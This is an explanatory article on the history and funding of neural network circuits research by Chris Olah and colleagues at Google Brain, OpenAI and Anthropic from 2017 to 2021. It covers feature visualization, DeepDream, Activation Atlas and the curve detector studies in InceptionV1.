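# Who paid for neural network circuits research: Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2017 to 2021

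## What is circuits research, and what does it need to keep going?

Circuits researchers try to explain a trained neural network by working out what each small part detects, then tracing how the connections between the parts combine simple detections into complicated ones. Their work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. More specifically, it is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover the computation inside a network, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software without its source code. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, coined the term. Between 2017 and 2021, he and a small group of collaborators ran the central program of circuits research while working for three employers in turn: Google Brain, which was an AI research group inside Google; OpenAI; and Anthropic, an AI company that Olah helped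 start.

### Neurons, weights, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, laid out in layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It takes the numbers that neurons in the layer before put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. If the total is negative, it passes on zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

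The weights (the w's, also called parameters) set how strongly one neuron affects another. A positive weight excites the later neuron and a negative one inhibits it. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers match the examples. They don't set the weights by hand, so they never write the program that results.

Most of the early circuits work concerned a single network, InceptionV1, which Google researchers built to recognize images. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports that the network was trained on ImageNet, a set of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and that the right class was among its top five guesses 89.5% of the time. Its nine main blocks of layers are named from mixed3a, near the input image, to mixed5b, near the output.

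A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. Often a single neuron represents it, but sometimes a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer does, which researchers call a direction. The network learns these features without anyone specifying them. *Curve Detectors* (2020), an article on one family of these neurons, points out that they appeared in a network trained only to classify images. Olah (2023) admitted to an audience in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that he had no compelling general definition of a feature.

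A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. Code is unreadable to someone who doesn't know what the variables hold. He said this is why researchers often published the weights of a network's first layer, whose inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels, but almost never looked at weights in later layers.

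So researchers have to study the neurons first. One method is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that make a given neuron fire. Another is feature visualization, which Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert presented in 2017 in Distill, an online journal of interactive articles. The researcher starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the chosen neuron's output keeps rising. A photograph of a dog may excite a neuron because of the head, the snout or the fur, and the photograph alone doesn't show which. In an image made by feature visualization, everything is there because it raised the neuron's output. Even so, Olah treats these images mainly as memorable labels for neurons, and wants much more evidence before he trusts a label.

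### The car detector

Neuron 447 in layer mixed4c responds to cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the circuits program, uses this neuron as a worked example. The essay's diagram links it to three units in the previous layer, mixed4b. In a 2023 talk, Olah identified them as a window detector, a wheel detector and a car-body detector.

Researchers can read from the weights where each part of the car has to appear. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, with one number for each relative position. A positive number in the top row means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires in the upper part of the area the grid covers. The window detector excites the car detector from the top of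 the grid, and the wheel detector excites it from the bottom. The car detector therefore fires for windows above wheels, wherever the car is in the photograph.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid gives windows a weight of 2 at the top, gives wheels a weight of 2 at the bottom, has zeros everywhere else, and the constant is −3. Windows alone yield 2 − 3 = −1, which is negative, so the output is zero. Windows above wheels yield 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. If the car is upside down, both parts fall on zeros and the output is zero again. The real grids are messier, and the published ones are simplified. Many of these neurons come after an intermediate step that compresses the data, and Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into and out of that step together, which ignores one of the points where negative totals become zero.

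A reading like this can be wrong, but it can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. Olah reports one such edit in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a 2020 talk. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. *Zoom In* describes the car circuit but reports no edit of that kind, so the evidence there is thinner than for the curve detectors, whose wiring is the subject of a whole article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

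In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping or refining its clean car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Their explanation is that sharing neurons lets the network represent more features than it has neurons, and that later layers can usually distinguish cars from dogs because the two seldom appear together. Superposition makes the network harder to study because it produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that researchers cannot consider separately.

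### Three claims, and a different aim

Olah and colleagues built the program on three claims, which they labeled speculative:

- **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

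They compared these claims with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and one was badly wrong. They thought a bold claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

Some researchers disputed the claim about features from the start, arguing that image networks rely mainly on texture or that people misread neurons that look meaningful. *Zoom In* defends the claim with evidence from long study of individual neurons and detailed tests on a few of them. Later work has tended to support the claim as worded, but has also shown the limits of studying neurons one at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It found curve detectors for orientations that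 no single neuron covered. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), polysemantic neurons had limited the original circuit analysis in the later layers.

Universality had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, recur in networks of several designs. Yet much of the program's value to funders depends on universality. If the same circuits form everywhere, researchers can apply some of what they learn from years of work on one aging image network to its successors. Otherwise, they have to start over with each new model, and *Zoom In* concedes that they would then need to pick a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

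Most interpretability researchers worked differently. A common tool was the saliency map, a heat map of one input image that marks the pixels that most affected the answer, typically by calculating how much the score for "car" would change if each pixel changed slightly. A saliency map takes little computation and works on the whole network at once. It may show that the wheels mattered in a photograph, but not how the network recognizes a wheel or what it does with wheels and windows once it has found them. A circuit does show that, for every image the network might receive, but only for a small part of the network. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said the largest circuit that anyone in his line of work had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The circuits researchers acknowledged that they were giving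 up breadth for statements they could check, a choice that is scientifically defensible but harder to justify to funders.

### What the work consumes

Circuits research mostly needs people's time. *Zoom In* describes "thousands of hours" spent studying individual neurons. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so this amounts to years of one person's work before there is much to publish. By mid-2020, according to Olah, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. The work also depended on experience. Olah had worked on interpretability for about seven years, on and off, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, and whoever paid him in those years also paid for approaches that he said had failed. One used topology to describe how networks bend their data, and another compressed a layer's activity into fewer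 dimensions.

The researchers also need trained models and computers to run them on. These needs were modest for InceptionV1, which already existed and which anybody could study using the same copy. Each feature visualization takes little computation, though it has to be repeated for thousands of neurons. Testing universality takes several networks. Studying the largest language models at full size is more expensive, because it requires access to systems that few organizations can afford to train. Not every question needs that, and Olah told his 2023 audience that people without much computing could work on superposition in particular.

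Circuits research also needs software. A grid of weights is hard to interpret until a program shows pictures of the neurons those weights connect. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), which covers the model's first five layers, lets a reader click on any neuron and see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. OpenAI also hosted Microscope, a website where outsiders could look up individual neurons. *Zoom In* credits four of its six authors with infrastructure in its contributor notes. Building and maintaining such tools takes engineering work that seldom leads to a separate publication.

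Circuits research also needs patience from whoever funds it, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Olah and colleagues described a field with no agreed way to judge results. Researchers from deep learning wanted a benchmark and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies, but neither measures whether a particular neuron detects curves. The group published long, interactive essays, full of pictures, in a young journal. They wrote openly of their worry that others found such research too qualitative to count as science. They took comfort from the history of the microscope, which by their account languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made its value obvious. Olah recalled in his 2023 talk that a colleague of many years had once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was "bullshit". An employer who shared that opinion, or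 who judged researchers by counting their conference papers, would have had little reason to keep the group on.

### Salary, grant or university post

There are three usual ways to pay for research of this kind, and they differ in who decides and for how long.

In industry, a manager decides whether to pay a researcher's salary and can reconsider the next quarter. The funding has no fixed term and continues as long as the company thinks the work is worth having. It usually comes with computers, engineers and colleagues. When the employer also lets the researcher choose the problem, the arrangement amounts to patronage, which is generous and quick to start.

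A grant funder judges a written proposal, often with the help of outside reviewers, and commits a fixed sum for a fixed period, commonly a few years. The funder is fairly unlikely to withdraw support during that period, but the researcher must persuade someone again when it ends. Some funders support a person and leave the plan open. Olah held one of these grants, the Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to skip university and work on his own projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults around him became far more supportive once he had it.

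At a university, one committee of academics hires a professor, and some years later another decides whether to grant tenure, based largely on publications that the discipline recognizes. A professor with tenure can pursue an unfashionable question for decades, but the post covers only their own salary. They still have to raise money for assistants and computing, usually through grants, and doctoral students leave after a few years, about when they have become good at the work.

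Circuits research developed through a series of papers. Olah and various co-authors published *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlas* in Distill before *Zoom In*, which opened the series called the Circuits thread. The rest of that series followed, then *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, and finally, at Anthropic, a first long paper on transformers, the networks behind language models.

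| Year | Olah's employer | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google Brain | *Feature Visualization* |
| 2018 | Google Brain, then OpenAI | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March) |
| 2019 | OpenAI | *Activation Atlas* |
| 2020 | OpenAI, until December | *Zoom In* (March); *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (April); *Curve Detectors* |
| 2021 | Anthropic | From the OpenAI period: *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March) and *Curve Circuits*. From Anthropic: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December) |

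## How did Google Brain come to pay for this work, and why did it move?

Google Brain began paying Chris Olah years before the circuits program existed. He had no degree, and he called the research results he could show "very modestly interesting". Most of what is known about how he joined comes from his 2021 career interview with 80,000 Hours, so it relies largely on his memory.

### From 3D printers to an internship

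Olah took a year off from university in Toronto to attend the trial of an acquaintance whom police had accused of making bombs. The court acquitted the man, and Olah never went back to his degree. During lulls in the case he had started designing 3D printers, and later he worked on free software for designing objects to print. In 2012 he won the Thiel Fellowship, which supported him for two years. After about a year he switched from 3D printing to neural networks.

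Olah gave several reasons for the switch. His main collaborator on the printing software had quit. His friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and later the head of Anthropic, had also brought him to dinner with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky told him that the 3D printing plan wasn't valuable but was a good way to build skills. This annoyed Olah at the time, though he was later grateful for it.

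The biggest influence on Olah was Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer in Toronto. Nielsen had campaigned for open science from 2008 to 2012 and was now on sabbatical, writing a book about neural networks. He ran a seminar series to practice the material, and Olah attended. By Olah's account, Nielsen treated him like a graduate student of his own for six months to a year. This was roughly the training a doctoral program offers, but Olah didn't need admission to a university, and the fellowship paid for his time.

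Olah next wrote to research groups, spending up to a week on a single email, and visited some of them to give talks. This led to an offer of a doctoral place, which he turned down. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of the founders of Google Brain, offered him an internship. It was extended repeatedly and lasted two years. For Google this was a small commitment, based on one senior person's judgment, and the company could have ended it at any point.

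Google Brain had about 30 people then, several of whom had children Olah's age. He built some models and contributed a little to TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, but he spent most of his time trying to find out what went on inside the networks. Much of what he tried failed. He could also draw, which could give a manager with doubts about interpretability a reason to keep him. He thought it plausible that for a while he was the best in the world at combining machine learning and illustration, and one of his illustrated tutorials has had several million readers.

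His lack of a degree was unusual even there. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016), a blogger's tally from a public question session the team held that August, reports that 78% of the team had a doctorate and 95% had a bachelor's degree, and calls Olah a "clear outlier". Dean could overlook the missing degree, but it still limited Olah's visa options. During the fellowship Olah had no US visa and lived in Canada. By 2021 he held one for an "alien of extraordinary ability", which he described as the main option for someone without an undergraduate degree.

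Accounts of Olah's time at Google differ. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, said he had spent four years at Google Brain, but later in the interview Olah said "five-ish" years, maybe six. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah* gives 2014 to 2018, and another account has the internship starting in 2015. Olah's own website lists his employers without dates. Secondary accounts are unreliable on other details too. Business Insider, reporting on the 2016 question session, wrongly placed his year of university in Texas. Two Google blog posts provide firmer dates, since their bylines list him as an intern in June 2015 and as a research scientist in March 2018. About four years fits best with the rest of his history, because a fellowship won in 2012, a year of 3D printing and at least six months with Nielsen leave little time for Google before 2014.

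### DeepDream

Olah's work at Google became famous through a project started by Alexander Mordvintsev, a software engineer at the company. Mordvintsev had found a way to make a network exaggerate whatever it detected in a picture, and gave a talk about it. Olah dropped his other work to join him. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented the results on Google's research blog, and the method became known as DeepDream.

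It starts with an ordinary photograph and one layer of a trained network. The program measures how strongly each neuron in the layer responds, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter those responses, and changes the pixels so that they grow. Then it repeats the process on the altered picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, later wrote the quantity that the program increases as a sum of squares over all the neurons in the layer:

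score = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …

Each a is one neuron's output. Squaring gives more weight to neurons that are already active. The slope of a² is 2a, so a neuron with an output of 4 has four times as much influence on how the pixels change as an equally sensitive neuron with an output of 1. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the bird detectors respond a little, the program makes the cloud more birdlike, and the detectors respond more on the next round. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while later layers produce whole objects. These are often animals because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals.

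A variation on the method was more useful for research. The program starts from random noise and changes it to raise the network's score for one class, such as "banana". When the researchers tried this with dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms. They guessed that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. An accuracy test might never reveal such a mistake, because an arm helps to identify a dumbbell in most photographs.

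The public was more interested in the pictures than in what they revealed about the networks. The enthusiasm of Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* was typical of the coverage. Olah remembered people being excited for a month or two, and a stream of emails from psychologists who wanted to study the resemblance to psychedelic images. He described one proposal, which he didn't pursue. He thought the attention did little for the research because he and his colleagues didn't yet understand what they had found, so they couldn't turn it into support for a program of understanding networks. He compared it to discovering that a distorted piece of glass enlarges things, before anyone has made a microscope. Developing the equivalent tool for studying networks took two more years.

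### Making the pictures readable

DeepDream amplifies a whole layer at once, so its images mix the interests of hundreds of neurons. *Feature Visualization* mostly concerns one neuron, or one channel, which is the same detector applied at every position in the image. The program repeats one step:

new image = old image + step size × slope of the neuron's output with respect to each pixel

On its own, this produces static, because the neuron responds strongly to fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs, and these obscure the content. Olah and his co-authors did not fully understand why these patterns form. They suspected that the patterns come from the points where the network shrinks its image grid, because calculating slopes backward through those points leaves a checkerboard pattern.

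Researchers reduce the static by regularization, which means adding constraints that favor some images over others. One approach penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image at every step, but this also removes real edges. Another uses a second model, trained on photographs, to keep the picture realistic. This gives the best-looking results, but makes it hard to tell whether a dog's ear came from the network under study or from the second model. The constraints need to be strong enough to prevent noise, but if they are too strong, the image may reveal little about the neuron.

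The authors relied largely on a third approach, moving the image slightly before each step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A pattern that excites the neuron only when every pixel lines up exactly will stop working after a small shift, but an ear will still excite it.

They combined this with a change in how the program takes its steps, which was the article's main technical contribution. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad shading to abrupt changes between adjacent pixels. The program adjusted the strengths of these waves instead of adjusting pixels directly, scaled them so that the finest ones changed more slowly, and treated colors in a similar way. This technique, called preconditioning, changes the route the program takes and therefore where it is likely to end up, but not which image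 would score highest. The pictures improved and appeared faster, though the authors couldn't tell whether preconditioning only sped up the search or also acted as a constraint.

An image can be easy to recognize and still give the wrong idea of what a neuron detects. The image generated for one neuron in the layer mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The authors then generated several images together and rewarded the program for making them differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs confirmed that the neuron responded to fur-like textures more broadly, including one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. The same technique revealed a polysemantic neuron in mixed4e, which responded to cats, foxes and cars. Examples like this led the authors to doubt that single neurons were always the right units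 to study.

### Connecting the pictures to decisions

By the end of 2017 the researchers could make a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Google Research's post announcing the work, *Feature Visualization* (2017), arranges such pictures in a sequence from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. But knowing what a neuron detects doesn't tell anyone whether the network used it. When the researchers announced their next article, in Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they called this the important thing missing from the previous year's work.

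*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) combined feature visualization with attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. At any position in a photograph, a layer produces a long list of neuron outputs. Olah and colleagues first paired each output with the picture that feature visualization produced for its neuron, then sorted the list by strength. The result, which they called a semantic dictionary, showed readers a floppy ear and a snout instead of indices and values.

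Next they estimated each neuron's effect on the answer with a simple rule:

contribution = neuron's output × rate at which the answer's score rises with that output

Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an output of 3, and each extra unit of output raises the score for "labrador retriever" by 0.5. The neuron contributes 1.5 to the score. A snout neuron with an output of 5 and a rate of 0.1 contributes only 0.5, although it fires more strongly. This method could show that the ear mattered, whereas a saliency map only marks pixels. The interface then let a reader see which detectors in earlier layers had contributed to the ear neuron.

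With hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, the display soon became unreadable. The paper therefore used a mathematical technique, matrix factorization, to collect neurons that fired together into a handful of groups. This grouping lost detail, and because the groups described only one photograph, every new image needed a new set.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with a long discussion of whether anyone should trust such displays. The rule above assumes that a neuron's effect stays proportional to its output, but neurons can interact, and then the credit each one gets depends on the order in which the calculation counts them. Other researchers had recently found many attribution methods unreliable. *Building Blocks* treats attribution between adjacent layers as sound, because the mapping from one layer to the next is essentially linear, and attribution over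 longer distances as riskier. The circuits researchers later mostly avoided the longer distances by studying the weights between neighboring layers directly. The Google articles supplied the labels for the neurons and an interest in tracing connections, but neither contains a worked-out circuit.

### Whom Google paid

Olah worked on all these projects, but the research depended heavily on Mordvintsev. Mordvintsev wrote the code used for all the experiments in *Feature Visualization*. He also discovered the effect behind preconditioning, which Olah then explained mathematically, and introduced the technique for generating varied images. The displays in the March 2018 article grew out of demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015 and Olah generalized in early 2017. An outside grant for Olah alone would not have paid for Mordvintsev's time.

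Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, the third author of the DeepDream post, were Google engineers. Ludwig Schubert, who helped build the software library and made the pictures of every channel, and Shan Carter, who helped design the 2018 displays, also worked at Google. Arvind Satyanarayan, who created most of the final displays, was a visiting researcher there. Katherine Ye, who prototyped some of the early displays, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Nielsen commented on both articles from outside the company.

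Google also let the group give its tools away. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the release of Lucid, the library used to make the pictures, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on the company's open-source blog. They also released notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures in a browser with no setup.

### Why Olah left

Olah told 80,000 Hours that a few years into the job he had developed a much stronger and "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability research, and he wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted to practice open-notebook science, in which researchers share work in progress and invite others to take part, and he saw no real downside to being that public about interpretability. He discussed this at length with his manager and with Dean. He said both were incredibly supportive, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the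 best place for it. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and founded the Clarity team there.

Steven Levy wrote in Wired (2025) that a paper in Distill led to Olah's job at OpenAI. This is compatible with Olah's own account, which explains why he left Google rather than how OpenAI came to hire him. Judging by date, the paper was more likely the 2018 article, although *Feature Visualization* would also fit. But a paper can't have been his only introduction, because he was already in regular contact with people at OpenAI while Google was paying him. Amodei, who by then worked at OpenAI, had been his friend since at least Olah's 3D printing days, and the two had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together. The acknowledgments in the 2018 article thank Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, for conversations about interpretability and safety, and Jack Clark, also of OpenAI, for help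 in reaching a wider audience.

It is harder to establish what was wrong with Google. It had let the group publish its articles and release its code, so openness about finished work was evidently not the obstacle. Sharing unfinished work is a bigger request, because large companies often review research before their employees publish it and a running public notebook would fit badly with that, but Olah doesn't give this as the reason. He also doesn't say whether he asked for staff and was refused, or whether OpenAI had already made him an offer when the three of them talked. "Supportive" could describe managers who were sorry to lose him, or who liked him but didn't want to pay for a team. His account is the only first-hand one, and he gave it about three years later, on friendly terms with everyone involved. The 2018 article also thanks Dean and Greg Corrado, another senior figure at Google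 Brain, for a supportive environment, but this is weak evidence because people rarely criticize their managers in acknowledgments.

Olah seems to have left on good terms, because researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Activation Atlas* together the following year. Lucid was free software and anyone could study InceptionV1, which made the move easier. He could continue with the same network and tools while another company paid him.

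## What did OpenAI's Clarity team do between 2018 and 2020?

At OpenAI, Olah went back to InceptionV1 and began studying its neurons in groups. In mid-2018 he noticed that several of them detected the same curve at different angles, and he built rough versions of experiments that *Curve Detectors* reported two years later. OpenAI had funded this work for well over a year when *Zoom In*, the first circuits article, appeared in March 2020.

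### The team and its open channel

By mid-2020 the Clarity team had five members. The slides of Olah's talk that year name Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov as his colleagues. The slides list Mordvintsev, Satyanarayan and other collaborators from the Google years separately as friends at other organizations.

The articles end with notes on who did what. Olah usually contributed at the early stages. He spotted the curve family, made the first prototypes of the experiments and worked out roughly how the network builds the detectors. Cammarata then did most of the detailed work on curves. Schubert, who had also worked at Google, built the system that spread experiments over many computers, and Petrov worked on infrastructure too. Goh helped to find many of the techniques for studying circuits closely, and was later first author of the team's study of CLIP, a newer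 model.

Membership is harder to establish for some people. Shan Carter, another former Google colleague, is listed at OpenAI in the byline of a March 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, but the slides from a few months later put him among the friends elsewhere. He still helped design figures for the curve articles. Chelsea Voss isn't on the slides, but *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published that December, lists her at OpenAI. Its byline gives no employer for Schubert.

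Olah had left Google partly because he wanted to share unfinished work, which he could do at OpenAI. Distill set up the Circuits thread as a running collection of short, exploratory articles, with room for critical comments from experts in neighboring fields. The group organized it through a public Slack channel. Anyone could join, suggest an article or ask for a small project, and previous contributors decided which articles to include. Cammarata built a system that let readers reproduce the figures from the curve articles in a browser.

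The channel had over 300 members by mid-2020 and over 600 by January 2021, but Olah counted only about 20 active participants in 2020. About ten of them were researchers from various institutions with their own circuits projects, and he mentioned several unpublished drafts. The channel seems to have brought in some work as well as readers. *Visualizing Weights*, a 2021 article in the thread, has eight authors, according to the publication database ML Anthology. Two of them, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, were not on Olah's list of the team.

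### Activation Atlas and Microscope

In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Activation Atlas*, the team's first well-known result. Feature visualization shows what excites one neuron, but a network represents a patch of an image with hundreds of neurons at once. *Activation Atlas* introduced a way to map the combinations of neuron activations that actually occur, but it did not study circuits.

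The researchers first ran a million photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, they picked one position at random and recorded the outputs of all the neurons in a layer at that position, which gave them a million lists of numbers. A standard algorithm then placed the lists on a flat surface so that similar ones tended to end up close together. The researchers laid a grid over the surface, averaged the lists in each square, and used feature visualization to make a picture that would produce each average. In the atlas, fur and animal faces sit in one region and buildings or landscapes in others, with gradual transitions between them.

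A reader can also filter the map to show which combinations favor one answer over another. The region that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" included something that looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching resembles teeth and gums. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to great white shark. Researchers could therefore use the atlas to find possible mistakes that nobody had thought to test for, then confirm them with a simple experiment. The atlas didn't show how the weights produced the mistake, and averaging can hide rare combinations.

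In 2020 OpenAI put Microscope online as a reference work. The team ran feature visualization in advance on the neurons of several vision networks, and the site showed the resulting pictures beside photographs that strongly activated each neuron. Anyone with a web browser could look up a neuron in a few seconds without programming. When *Curve Detectors* came out, the site didn't yet show weights, but the team expected to add them soon.

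Olah told 80,000 Hours that because everyone was studying the same network, one organization could prepare the pictures once for all of them. Any researcher could then refer to a neuron by its web address, and others could check the claim. The pictures were most useful for a first look. They could suggest that a neuron detects curves, but the Clarity team wanted stronger evidence.

### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

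The team chose curves partly to persuade skeptics. Most researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and only a few layers separate the neurons from the pixels. *Curve Detectors* concentrates on ten neurons in the layer mixed3b. Cammarata and his co-authors spent months on these neurons, though they had expected to spend a week.

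The team wanted to show that curves themselves, not something that tends to occur with them, make the ten neurons fire. It also wanted to show that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colors and textures, have no important second function, and together cover every orientation.

Feature visualization gave the first evidence. Every image it produced for these neurons contained a curve, even when the researchers rewarded variety. But this method only finds what excites a neuron most, so it wouldn't reveal any weak responses to unrelated things.

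The researchers sampled photographs at every level of response, mostly for a single neuron, number 379, which fires only 11% of the time. The photographs that excited it most had curves at the angle shown in its feature visualization. Curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker responses, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle inhibited it most.

Many of the photographs that activated neuron 379 most strongly showed clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. To check, the researchers multiplied the output of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting the two, which gives each one's exact contribution to neuron 379's total. They then made a picture of these contributions for each photograph, and the pictures for the clocks showed the arc of the rim.

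Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve facing another way. His labels matched the neuron's strong responses well. He had seen no curve in many of the images that produced moderate responses, but pictures of what contributed to the neuron's response revealed faint curves in a number of them. He had stared at so many curves that he was getting afterimages and couldn't be sure what he was looking at. The authors suggest that the neuron detected curves better than a human in these cases. That is possible, but the pictures show what drove the neuron, so they aren't an independent check on whether a curve was there.

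Counting images gave a more awkward result. Strong responses are extremely rare, so the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images across the dataset that fit the "curve" label. "Curve Detectors" attributes this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves. It argues that researchers should weight each response by its size instead of counting images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an output of 1 for 90 images and an output of 50 for two images. The two strong responses are about 2% of the cases, but they make up 100 of the neuron's total output of 190, and later layers receive that output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's activity, though a skeptic could reasonably want a higher share. The paper calls the measure conservative and attributes the rest to labeling errors and noisy images.

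The best evidence that the neurons detect curves came from images the researchers drew themselves, a method borrowed from neuroscience. They could vary the angle and the radius of a curve separately and measure every response. Some simple drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference. The researchers also drew sharp angles, in case the neurons responded to any shape that pointed the right way. These produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The drawings also showed that the detectors are fragile, since a barely visible change in a curve could alter the response by several standard deviations.

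To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of them. As that neuron stopped firing, the next one started. However, there were two large gaps between the neurons' preferred angles, and some smaller ones. The researchers attributed the gaps partly to other neurons in the layer that respond to curves at two different angles. The detectors that *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found fall inside these gaps, so the team was right that the neurons form a family, but had looked for all its members among single neurons.

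### Reading the algorithm and rebuilding it

Knowing what a neuron detects does not explain how the network detects it. Cammarata and colleagues explained this for curves in *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, clearly summarized the paper that year in his Alignment Newsletter.

The network builds a curve from short straight pieces. The earliest neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these into crude line detectors, then into better line detectors and small curve detectors, and finally into the ten neurons in mixed3b. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape the later neuron detects. For example, a neuron for the top of a circle needs a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right. Curves facing the opposite way inhibit it.

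This might have taken a separate explanation for every neuron, but the network repeats itself. Olah and colleagues call the pattern equivariance. Rotating the image has the same effect as switching to the next detector in the family, so the weights must rotate too. If T stands for a rotation, the rule for the weight from neuron a to neuron b is:

weight(a → b) = weight(T(a) → T(b))

Apart from rotation, the weights between two detectors depend only on the angle between them. Connecting ten small curve detectors to ten larger ones takes 100 grids of weights, but if this rule holds exactly, only ten are distinct and the rest are rotated copies. According to Shah, symmetries like this reduced how much of the curve circuit people needed to understand by a factor of about 50.

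The team tested its explanation of the circuit by rebuilding it. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers of an empty network, without any training. In his slides, Olah calls this a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying the original. According to Shah, Olah set the weights without looking at those in InceptionV1. The team then gave both networks the same drawn curves, and the handmade neurons responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones across a range of angles and radii.

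It is much harder to get a working curve detector by writing down 50,000 parameters from a wrong explanation than to come up with a plausible explanation for a few weights after looking at them. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers could even replace the part of the original network they had understood with a handwritten version, which he called a very high standard for understanding a system.

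The rebuilt circuit was not a full copy, however, because the trained detectors work on curves of many colors and textures and the handmade ones did not. The experiment shows that the algorithm Cammarata and colleagues described is enough to detect plain curves, but not that the trained weights do nothing else. Some of those weights evidently provide the tolerance for color and texture that the copy lacked. Even so, no other part of InceptionV1 had been explained so thoroughly, and this is the circuit that critics and supporters have argued about since.

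### The rest of the Circuits thread

The thread's other articles were broader and less detailed. The second sorted the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families, such as color detectors, line detectors and fur detectors. It began with Olah's resolution to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. The team had studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes, and it warned that many of the categories were only for convenience.

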